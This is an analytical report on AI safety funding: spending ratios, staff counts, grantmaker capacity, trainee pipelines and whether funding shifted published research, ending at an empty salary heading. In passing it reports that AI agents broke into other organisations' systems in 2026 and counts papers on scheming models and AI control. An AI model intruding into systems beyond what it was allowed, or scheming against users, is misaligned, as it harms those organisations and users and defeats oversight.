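Many people quote a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between spending on AI capabilities and spending on safety, and attribute it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Checking whether the ratio was accurate in the past would require its date and the two totals behind it. Checking whether it describes 2025 or 2026 is easier.

If capabilities spending means the four companies' capex, it was about 1,170 times Coefficient's safety commitments in 2025 and should be 730 times them in 2026. With all philanthropic funders included, the ratio falls from about 720 to 1 in 2025 to about 395 to 1 in 2026. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 would put safety funding at $41 million in 2025 and $73 million in 2026, but Coefficient alone committed more than eight times as much in 2025 and expects to commit almost fourteen times as much in 2026.

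Company research budgets fit the claim of a 10,000-to-1 ratio even less well. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent 40 to 54 times as much on R&D as philanthropists gave to AI safety. To reach 10,000 to 1, the two companies would have needed to spend $5.7 trillion.

The ratio doesn't fit 2023 either, at least for safety funding as a whole. Multiplying that year's $80 million in safety funding by 10,000 gives $800 billion, which is more than the four companies expect to spend on capex in 2026, and they spent far less in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest data-centre companies quadrupled their capex between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2026.

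A ratio of 10,000 to 1 is more defensible if it compares private investment with public grants for safety. The four companies' capex in 2024 was about 33,000 times the $7.5 million of public money in that year's NSF safety programme. The ratio of their 2026 capex to the full $40 million for AI Forge is lower, at 18,000 to 1. So 10,000 to 1 may be too low for American government grants.

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a forum post that calls for more alignment funding, uses a ratio of 1,000 to 1 between capabilities and alignment spending. That is close to the ratio of capex to Coefficient's commitments in 2025, but too high for 2026. It is roughly twenty times too high if capabilities spending means research spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both ratios are also less accurate if the companies do a lot of alignment research themselves.

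### When company spending would exceed philanthropy

The companies don't publish their alignment budgets, but we can calculate how large those budgets would need to be to exceed philanthropic funding. The philanthropic total of $566 million is about 3% of OpenAI's 2025 R&D budget of $19.2 billion. If OpenAI spent more than that share on alignment, it spent more than all the philanthropic funders combined.

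The threshold is lower when several companies are counted together. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five developers with the most compute had a combined three to three and a half times as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If their research budgets were in the same proportion, the five spent $58–67 billion on R&D that year. This assumption is crude because companies pay different prices for compute and use different amounts of it for research. The table shows how the threshold changes with budget size.

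| Combined research budgets | Share needed to exceed $566m (2025) | Share needed to exceed $1.85bn (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| $25bn | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| $60bn | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| $120bn | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| $180bn | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The $25 billion row is close to the combined 2025 research budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the $60 billion row is close to those of all five developers. Research budgets have grown since then. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, so the five developers' budgets might double or triple to $120–180 billion. The developers would then need to spend 1.0% to 1.5% of their budgets on alignment to exceed philanthropy, compared with about 0.9% in 2025, so philanthropic growth has raised the threshold only a little.

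The companies were plausibly already above it. A combined safety staff of 300 might cost them $180 million to $600 million a year. The low figure is 0.3% of a combined $60 billion, and the high figure is slightly more than philanthropy gave in 2025. Heavy use of compute would add to either figure.

OpenAI's former Superalignment team reportedly received 1–2% of the company's compute. The same share of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 would be $170–340 million, or 30–60% of all philanthropic funding for alignment that year. It is not known whether any OpenAI team working on the same problem received that much in 2025.

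Whether the companies have passed the threshold could depend entirely on how alignment is defined. If reinforcement learning from human feedback counts, they probably passed it long ago, but if only research on controlling much more capable systems counts, they could be below it.

Changes in developers' internal spending could also affect the overall share more than any likely increase in grants. If the five developers had combined research budgets of $60 billion in 2025 and spent 1% on alignment, total alignment funding, including philanthropy, would have been about $1.2 billion, or 1.9% of the combined total. If they had spent 5%, alignment funding would have been about $3.6 billion, or 5.9%, with a sixth coming from philanthropy.

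## How many people the money employs and what limits its use

The AI safety field can hire many more people even if alignment takes only a small share of research spending. Stephen McAleese, who compiled the funding *Overview*, estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers count as one. Over that period, technical research grew from about 300 FTEs to 600, and other work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500.

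### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find with web searches and an AI research tool. He estimated each one's staff size from its website, LinkedIn and its publications, though he describes the final numbers as intuitive guesses. His 2025 lists contain about 70 technical organisations and nearly 50 non-technical ones.

A rise from 300 to 600 technical staff in three years is 26% a year, but McAleese reports growth of 21%. The lower rate comes from a curve he fitted to the years 2010 to 2025, assuming that every organisation had its present number of staff from the start. For example, he gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff in 2025, so he also counts 30 in 2010, the year the company began. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. One commenter who was in the field in 2015 thought McAleese's figure of about 50 for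 that year should be 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that it was too high.

The 26% rate is probably too high, because McAleese found more organisations the second time, including some that already existed in 2022. The fourth row of the table shows how much this could matter by adding up the 2025 staff of the organisations on his 2025 lists that existed by 2022.

| | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
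|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2022 count | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| McAleese's 2025 count | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Yearly growth between the two counts | 26% | 71% | 40% |
| 2022 staff, from the 2025 lists | about 400 | about 300 | about 700 |
| Yearly growth using that figure | 14% | 19% | 16% |

The second method ignores hiring by existing organisations, so 16% is probably too low for the whole field, just as 40% is probably too high. The gap is widest for non-technical work. Organisations that existed in 2022 account for about 300 of the 500 people in 2025, three times McAleese's non-technical count for 2022. Some of these organisations hired in the meantime, but much of the apparent fivefold growth must come from the 2025 count listing more organisations and defining the field more broadly.

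### Who is missing from the count

McAleese accepts that he is counting people who work at AI safety organisations and using that number as a stand-in for the size of the field. A university researcher who spends half the week on alignment and half on other work with language models doesn't appear in the count. The lists include some university research groups, but they can miss people who work only on safety if they neither describe their work that way nor belong to a safety organisation. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese wrote that he suspects academic safety work has grown faster than the new organisations.

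A researcher at CHAI, the academic centre, pointed out that the list also lacked many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety institutes. He estimated that CHAI had about 18 technical staff, while the list gave 10. Other errors make the total too high. McAleese listed Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other, and said he would remove the duplicate. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge is listed with 25 people, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

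These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about staff numbers at frontier AI companies. In the technical list, McAleese estimates that OpenAI has 15 people, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. He based the numbers on the companies' research agendas and publications, and counted teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability. He acknowledges that this misses staff who work on safety only some of the time. One commenter thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

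A later count found far more safety staff. In March 2026 the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, about 3%, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. It counted 119 at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none would give its own.

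The two counts cover different kinds of work. Glass.ai counted people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report software bugs for a reward. Much of that work is AI safety but not alignment. Replacing McAleese's 85 people at three companies with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 1,100 to about 1,400.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rise each time he revises them. The commenter reasoned that if this pattern continues, the true number of technical staff is 50–100% higher than the present count, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his assumption about how they grow. The new assumption explains some of the increase, but if each search finds older organisations that the last one missed, the current list is probably incomplete too.

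No comparable count of the whole field seems to exist for 2026. It is also unclear whether safety has kept pace with the rest of AI research. One commenter estimated that the capabilities workforce grows by 30–40% a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, though many of them are not researchers. AI safety's share of all AI researchers probably fell if safety grew by 16% a year, but may have held steady if it grew by 40%.

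### Why money has grown faster than staff

Funding has grown faster than the number of people it employs. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025, and the main funders together expect to give about 3.3 times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Even the higher estimate of staff growth is only 40% a year.

The main funders gave $566 million in 2025, or about $515,000 for each of the field's 1,100 people. If the field grew by another 40% in 2026, to 1,540 people, the expected $1.85 billion would come to $1.2 million each. Philanthropy doesn't pay the roughly 250 of the 1,100 who work for large AI companies or governments, so the amount for each person it could be supporting is higher. But some of the money pays for trainees who are not on McAleese's lists.

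Funding could grow faster than staff for three reasons. If people have become more expensive, research grows more slowly than funding. If grantees haven't yet spent the money, the hiring will come later. If grantees are buying more compute, each researcher can run larger experiments, and the amount of research could grow without much hiring.

Unspent money probably explains much of the 2026 gap, since some of that year's largest grants cover two or three years. Telling the other two explanations apart would require grantees' accounts, but the largest grants give some idea of how much organisations expect to grow.

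### How fast organisations can grow

Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million over two years comes to at least $35 million a year, or $3.5 million for each of the 10 technical staff McAleese counted there in 2025. Redwood can't be planning to spend all of that on its current team's pay. If each researcher cost $1 million a year including compute, the grant would support at least 35 people, more than three times McAleese's count. Hiring more slowly would leave more money for compute.

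Coefficient Giving says its $68 million grant to Epoch AI over three years is more than double its support over the previous four. The grant provides nearly $23 million a year, at least 2.7 times the old average. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, expanding its work on data and benchmarks and adding research on the economics of AI. Its funding from Coefficient and its capacity are growing at about the same rate, which suggests that Epoch doesn't expect its costs per person to rise much.

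McAleese's two lists together include 25 people at Epoch. If tripling its capacity meant employing 75 people, the grant would provide about $300,000 a year for each, less than a tenth of Redwood's figure before any hiring. Epoch publishes data and analysis, whereas Redwood runs experiments on AI models, so it makes sense that Redwood would need more compute. An average for the whole field doesn't show differences this large.

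The $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute is better evidence of how fast a funder can act than of how fast an organisation can grow. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and wants to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the money in 12 days, but he still has to set up the institute and persuade mathematicians to join. The money could enlarge the field more than a grant to an existing organisation would if the institute attracts people who would otherwise have stayed in pure mathematics.

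Coefficient Giving also wants to create more new organisations. In September 2026 it launched a call for founders, described in its *Project Tailwind*. According to Manifund, it offers $200,000 to $2 million to start an organisation, $2 million to $20 million for the next stage, and $20 million to more than $200 million for one ready to expand. Coefficient is using talent scouts, rewarding people who refer successful founders, and approaching possible founders itself. It thinks many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

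The stages limit how much Coefficient can lose on an untested team. The largest sums therefore depend on people who have already built something, and an organisation that receives $1 million in late 2026 is unlikely to be ready for $100 million in 2027. Coefficient makes exceptions for founders it trusts, such as Geoffrey Irving, whose new organisation Resolution began with $160 million.

### The shortage of grantmakers

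Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on what its AI and biosecurity work can achieve. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late November 2025, after tripling its headcount in a year. Its grants for technical research also more than tripled, and the team judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. This suggests that a lack of time to find and assess projects, rather than a shortage of good ones, limited the team's grants in 2024.

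That is reasonable evidence of a shortage, but the people who judged the new grants had also made them. Many of the grants were also less than a year old, too recent to show results. An outsider would want to see what the extra research produced before concluding that Coefficient had not lowered its standard.

In 2026, a commenter who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) questioned whether there was a shortage. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient didn't just give it to them. SFF's part-time recommenders move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if they choose well, grantmaking is easy enough for Coefficient to do the same, and that if it is too hard for them, SFF should stop.

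A senior Coefficient grantmaker gave several reasons why a good organisation might lack money. Some want to rely less on Coefficient. Others could use more money, but not well enough to justify a grant ahead of other projects. Coefficient may also have funded an organisation recently and lack the time to reconsider it every few months. He added that the new staff would spend most of their time working out which organisations the field lacks and recruiting people to found them, which is harder than judging applications.

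The reply explains how a shortage can exist alongside known opportunities. It also means that the shortage depends partly on Coefficient's choice to seek out founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. But a funder that relies on applications doesn't necessarily need fewer staff per dollar. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient expects to give about twice as much per staff member as SFF, which uses applications and outside recommenders. The staff numbers below include a share of operations and communications staff.

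| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff on AI safety (FTE) | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | 3 | $83m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40m | 1 | $40m |
| Coefficient Giving | $1bn | 75 | $13m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200m | 18 | $11m |
| Astralis Foundation | $100m | 12 | $8m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64m | 10 | $6m |
| Manifund | $8m | 2 | $4m |

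The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least reliable, because only three members of its AI resilience team are publicly known and most of the money is a forecast. SFF's figure leaves out its twelve part-time recommenders. Manifund's figure is low mostly because its grants are small, and a $50,000 grant can take nearly as much checking as one for $1 million.

Coefficient has been adding staff. In July 2026 Manifund counted about 30 Coefficient grant staff who seemed to work on AI safety, and by November there were 43 on AI-focused teams, though some of the increase could come from a change in how Manifund classified them. Coefficient has had difficulty hiring. It often hires fewer people than it intends to, and in May it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. But its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, a month after it said it was hiring aggressively. It may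 have filled its immediate vacancies, or its managers may have needed time to train new hires.

A senior researcher who becomes a grantmaker gives up research that few others can do, so Coefficient often hires people soon after university and trains them. Junior grantmakers can learn quickly, but they need supervision from managers who are short of time.

### Many trainees, few senior researchers

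The supply of junior researchers is large. The field's fellowships expect a total of 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of everyone working in AI safety in 2025. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If all did, they would receive roughly 70,000 to 80,000 applications for those places, although one person may apply to several programmes.

The organisations that McAleese lists can't be hiring most of these graduates. If 80% of 2,000 graduates took such jobs, as MATS reports for its alumni, they would more than double the number of staff in a year. Some fellows return to university, join companies, or go on to a second fellowship. MATS is one of the best-known programmes, so its placement rate is probably higher than average.

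Many fellowships leave places unfilled despite having so many applicants. New researchers need someone experienced to supervise them, and organisations with few senior staff prefer to hire people who can already work alone. Demand for junior staff could fall further as AI systems take over more routine coding and analysis. More fellowships of the same kind would then produce more job seekers but little extra research.

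Research managers could ease this shortage even if they are not outstanding researchers, because each can help several junior colleagues do better work. Some newer programmes are for experienced people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Such programmes probably cost more than student fellowships because they recruit people who already have good jobs.

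Organisations also need people to run finance, recruitment and other operations. An advertisement for a general role can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. Candidates who know the field tend to be junior, while those with long management experience often know little about AI safety. One unfilled post as head of operations can delay the hiring of several researchers, so a large research grant may go unspent because nobody is available to manage the growth.

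The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker. Coefficient says a lack of talented people is holding back progress, and Project Tailwind is a response to that. A shortage of founders is plausible, because most training selects people for research ability, which may exclude some who would be good at building an organisation. Founders also take on more risk than researchers without necessarily earning more or gaining higher status. But nobody seems to have published figures on how many suitable founders apply to the field's start-up programmes, or how many new organisations survive.

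### Fast grants and the risk of waste

If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a project that waits six months for a funding decision loses much of the time in which it could be useful. A cautious funder that takes longer over each decision therefore delays research, including at good organisations it would have funded anyway.

Small grants can spread funding decisions among more people. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Most people know a few promising projects through their work or friends, and can recognise them without a long investigation. The argument is strongest for the first few grants, because a part-time grantmaker who has already funded the best projects they know of has no special advantage in finding more.

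SFF uses a similar system on a larger scale. About 40 people each have $400,000 to $500,000 to award as fast grants, or about $20 million in total, up from $4 million when the programme began. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round of grants worth $5,000 to $50,000 each. Even if half of that round achieved nothing, the loss would be $500,000.

Mistakes at Coefficient's scale cost much more. If a tenth of its $1 billion for 2026 went to projects that achieved nothing, the loss would be $100 million, more than the three main funders gave to AI safety in 2023. Two grantmakers recommended Redwood's grant, and two others recommended Epoch's. Both organisations had a record that the grantmakers could examine, so they could judge more than a proposal. A new institute gives them less evidence, and an experienced founder only partly makes up for that.

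Slower processes can miss things too. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writes that as an SFF recommender he worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing it because it found some of the recipient's public statements objectionable. It had already paid the same person an earlier fast grant.

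Money can be wasted even when a project doesn't fail. An organisation that receives too much may hire people it can't supervise, or buy compute before it knows which experiments to run. It may also draw senior staff away from a better project, which is a serious loss in a field with so few of them. Paying in stages reduces these risks, because a funder can stop if the first hires go badly, but it takes up more of the grantmakers' time, which fast grants are meant to save.

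## Whether alignment funding changed what AI researchers study

Safety research makes up a much larger share of the AI literature than it did in 2019, but most of the new safety papers have no recorded link to a safety organisation or an alignment funder. If alignment funding changed what AI researchers study, it probably did so mostly through people and ideas that influenced researchers who received none of it.

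### Two counts of safety papers

The wider of two counts comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. AI safety research grew 312% over that period and made up about 2% of all AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported almost the same growth (315%) and the same share for 2017 to 2022.

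ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes the method. Staff read a sample of articles and marked the ones about safety. They then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were about safety. They used the rules' output to train a model, which sorted every English-language AI article in ETO's collection.

ETO's later data, for 2019 to 2024, suggest a slightly higher share of about 3%. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles in all. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles. ETO has revised its underlying data, so the rise from 2% may not be real.

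The narrower count, from the forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences that accept 20–30% of submissions. An AI model read each paper's title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

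| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS should not change the 2026 percentage much. The totals for accepted papers look accurate, because *Whose Safety?* (2026), a separate study of ten conferences, reports almost the same totals for these three in most years.

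### Why the two results differ

ETO defines safety more broadly than the conference study does, so its share ought to be higher. ETO counts work on bias, explainability and the robustness of any AI system, as well as alignment. The conference study limits its safety class to work on misaligned or highly capable systems, and puts fairness and most work on explaining ordinary models in other classes.

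But ETO also compares safety research with a much broader body of work. About 10% of its AI articles apply AI to medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. A paper that uses a standard model to read X-rays counts as AI research but is unlikely to concern alignment. At the three conferences, a larger share of the papers is about the models themselves.

Most of the gap between 2% and 8.3% comes from the different years they cover. ETO's 2% is an average for the six years ending in 2023, while the 8.3% is for 2026 alone. From 2019 to 2023 the conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%, about half of ETO's share for nearly the same years. Including 2024 raises the conference figure to 1.9%, compared with about 3% for ETO. ETO's data stop just before the two years in which the conference share was highest.

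Classification errors could also affect the results a great deal, because safety papers are rare. If ETO's model wrongly marked 1% of the 1.85 million AI articles as safety, that would add 18,500 articles, a third of ETO's safety total. The conference study's rate of such errors must be lower than 1% for old papers, since it classified only 9 papers from 2019 as safety, and 1% of that year's papers is 27. Its error rate may be higher for recent papers, many of which are close to the boundary between safety and other research. For example, the safety class includes 457 papers on alignment training, which can make a model more useful as well as safer. Leaving them out would lower the safety share for the whole period from 4.2% to 3.4%.

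A third count suggests that safety may have grown at the expense of related subjects rather than capabilities research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness and explainability as well as security and safety. The number of these papers at six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share of papers at the general AI conferences stayed near 8%. Between 2023 and 2025, papers on security and safety rose from 276 to 641, while those on transparency and explainability stayed at about 400.

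Some researchers who used to explain or attack image classifiers may now do similar work on chatbots and call it safety. The flat share could also be misleading, because a keyword list can miss subjects that have new names.

### How many safety papers have a funder behind them

The conference study also searched the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used an AI model to check each match. It verified a link to at least one of these for about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose text could be retrieved. The share with a link fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 (56%) to 150 of 954 in 2026 (16%). Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but about a third of the papers from before 2026 had a link, so the decline is probably real.

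Without the linked papers, safety's share in 2026 would still have been about 7%. They account for about 1.1 percentage points, or one-seventh, of the 8-point rise since 2019. Alignment funders are responsible for only part of that, because the list of organisations includes AI companies that pay their own researchers. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 of the linked papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51.

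Open Philanthropy is the philanthropic funder that safety papers acknowledge most often. It appears in 120 papers, about 5% of the total, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that large technology companies funded 10% of all papers at top AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. Overall, 61% of the conference papers acknowledged a funder, most often a public or nonprofit institution. Ordinary research grants therefore probably paid for many of the safety papers that have no tracked funder.

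The researchers think they missed about 10% of the connections to organisations, such as thanks to a mentor deep in an appendix. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure from 16% to less than 18%. A more serious limitation is that alignment funders pay for many things besides conference papers, including policy work, training, and research published as reports, preprints and blog posts. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy had spent $336 million on AI safety since 2017, or $2.8 million for every paper that credits it, which is more than any paper costs.

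### Four explanations for the rise

Money is one of at least four possible causes, and each should leave different traces in the data.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What the counts show |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment money | Growth follows the grants and is fastest where the money goes | One-seventh of the rise came from linked papers |
| Chatbots that anyone can study | A jump soon after late 2022, in many countries at once | Safety's share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 |
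| Demand from AI companies | Growth in subjects that help companies prepare a product for release | Companies' own papers concentrate on alignment and testing |
| Researchers following a growing subject | Newcomers without ties to the field, working on topics that are easy to publish | The linked share has fallen, and four subjects account for 73% of the papers |

The timing of the jump in safety papers at the 2024 conferences fits the release of chatbots better than the growth in funding. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers submitted most papers for those conferences between September 2023 and May 2024, which gave them about a year to do the work. Philanthropic funding grew by only about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023 and began to surge in 2024, too late for most of those papers. A grant from 2021 could have paid for a student whose first safety paper appeared in 2024,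 but slow growth in grants would not normally produce a sudden jump in papers.

Interest in language models grew widely in these years. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886%. An earlier rise in safety research may have a similar cause. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, shows safety publications increasing since 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning is part of the reason. Most of the first large round of alignment grants also began funding work in 2016, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of the grants from that of deep learning in that period.

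Comparing countries provides another test. Most of the largest alignment funders and their grantees are in the United States and Britain, so if funding were the main cause of its growth, safety research should have grown fastest there.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of the country's AI articles | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
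| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all six countries, which suggests a cause common to all of them. Growth was slowest in the United States, which is evidence against money as the main cause, though ETO's broad definition and the countries' different starting points weaken that evidence. The United States still has the highest share, and early funding may have helped it get ahead. ETO's *Documentation* warns that the data leave out articles without an English title or abstract, so some of China's growth could come from researchers who started publishing in English.

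Some evidence also supports company demand as an explanation. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Their totals imply that about 15% of the company papers and 12% of the university papers fell in that category. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and left research on ethics and bias to the universities.

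One would expect this pattern if companies study what they need to sell a product, though they publish only part of what they study. Their choices may also influence academics. Strauss and colleagues found that the safety papers of Anthropic, of OpenAI and of Google DeepMind were each cited far more than those of any of the six universities.

Academics also have career reasons to follow a growing subject. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers and argues that most of them serve their authors' careers more than they reduce danger. The post is weak evidence, because its writer was new to the field and was guessing at other people's motives.

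The subjects of the conference papers are better evidence. Interpretability accounts for 28% of them, alignment training for 20%, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) for 13%, and red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, for 12%. All four suit academics who have access to a language model and want a measurable result. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, although Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, which pioneered the subject, about $25 million from 2021 to 2023. If grants strongly influenced what academics study, there should be more papers on control. But the study assigns each paper only one subject, so some control research may be among the 53 papers on monitoring.

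The four causes can also work together, because each new safety paper, whatever prompted it, gives the next researcher something to build on.

### The case for indirect influence

A funder can change a research field without paying for most of its papers, probably most of all by training researchers. MATS, which grew from a $250,000 grant, led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation. Once its graduates move to a university not on the study's list, their later papers may show no link to a funder. If, for example, a third of the 804 unlinked papers in 2026 had an author trained by a funded programme, funding would have played a part in 44% of that year's safety papers instead of 16%.

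Funded work can also spread through citations. To build the database of 4,000 papers, its author began with about 350 safety papers and looked for others that cited at least three of them. The search found about 8,000, of which an AI model classified about 3,000 as safety papers with high confidence. Thousands of papers outside the field, or on its edge, therefore cited several safety papers. Citation is a loose measure of influence, since researchers often cite work they barely use. Companies also paid for some of the most important early papers, including much of the first research on interpreting language models, so not all of this influence came from philanthropy.

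The best examples of indirect influence are topics that funders supported before others took them up. Redwood developed AI control with philanthropic money, and AI Forge, the American government programme, now offers universities grants to study it. Public money for a topic can bring in many academics who have never applied to an alignment funder. Tests for dangerous abilities and research on models that scheme against their users have followed a similar path. Both were almost absent from the conferences in the early years, and the study now counts 55 papers on dangerous abilities and 34 on scheming.

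Even here, it is uncertain what would have happened without the funding. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, companies and governments would have wanted research on control whether or not Redwood existed. But without the earlier grants, they would have had fewer methods to start from and fewer people who knew how to use them. The funders may have caused this research to begin several years earlier, which would matter a great deal if transformative AI is close.

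### Evidence that would separate influence from coincidence

Medical research provides a model for a better test. In *Scientist led or mission oriented?*, Myers (2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers and shifted their work closer to the grant's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

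Persuading scientists to change what they study is also expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to make a 30% change in the content of their research. At that price, the $157 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical research in 2025 would have redirected about 39 scientists. Alignment funders may pay much less, because a machine learning researcher can often use the same models and code for a safety project, whereas a biologist may need a new laboratory. Many alignment grants also go to students who have not yet specialised. The paper also finds that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost, because they attract more productive scientists.

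An alignment funder could run the same comparison with its own records. For applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one, it would measure the share of their papers that were about safety before the decision and five years later. If both groups moved towards safety at the same rate, the grants did not cause the change.

Training programmes have enough applicants for such a study. Suppose 40% of the people a programme accepted were working on safety five years later, compared with 30% of those it narrowly rejected. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 350 people in each group, which MATS could reach in a year or two at its present size.

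Researchers could also compare Future Fund grantees who had received their money before FTX collapsed with those who never received it, because the date of the bankruptcy had nothing to do with the quality of their work. The study would have to account for grantees who found another donor and any who left the money unspent.

Comparing funded and rejected applicants would still miss indirect influence, because both groups can read the funded papers. If those papers drew both groups into safety, the comparison would show no effect even though the funding had worked. Researchers would also need to trace newcomers' ideas by checking which earlier papers supplied the main method or data and who funded those papers. Interviews could establish when and why each newcomer changed subject. If most newcomers started from company papers or from using a chatbot, the case for philanthropic influence would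 be weak, even if the field's funders had backed the same topics earlier.

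## Whether alignment funding changed pay and access to compute

Economists call a buyer a price taker if it has to pay the going rate, and a price setter if its own purchases move that rate. A university hiring one more programmer pays the going rate, but a mine that employs most of a town helps to set wages there because workers have few other employers to choose from. Alignment funders could be in either position, depending on how many other employers want the same researchers.

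When new jobs appear, pay rises by roughly the percentage increase in demand divided by the sum of two effects of a 1% pay rise: the percentage increase in people who want the work and the percentage of jobs that employers cut. Suppose grants create 200 research jobs and both effects are 1%, so pay rises half as much as demand. The four frontier AI companies in Glass.ai's count have more than 11,000 employees. In a market of that size, the new jobs raise demand by 1.8% and pay by 0.9%. If only the roughly 600 people already in technical safety research can do the jobs, demand rises by a third and pay by about 17%.

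Funders could therefore set pay for experienced alignment researchers while accepting the market rate for AI researchers in general. Nonprofit pay could rise whether funders set the market rate or follow it, so the order of events is better evidence. If funders set pay across the industry, nonprofits would raise salaries first, and companies would then raise pay more for alignment researchers than for other researchers of the same seniority. If funders follow the market, companies would raise pay first, and nonprofits would cite those raises as the reason for their own. Pay differences among nonprofits are another test, because a nonprofit that accepts the market rate pays about the same whether it is rich or poor.

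### Salaries at universities, nonprofits and companies

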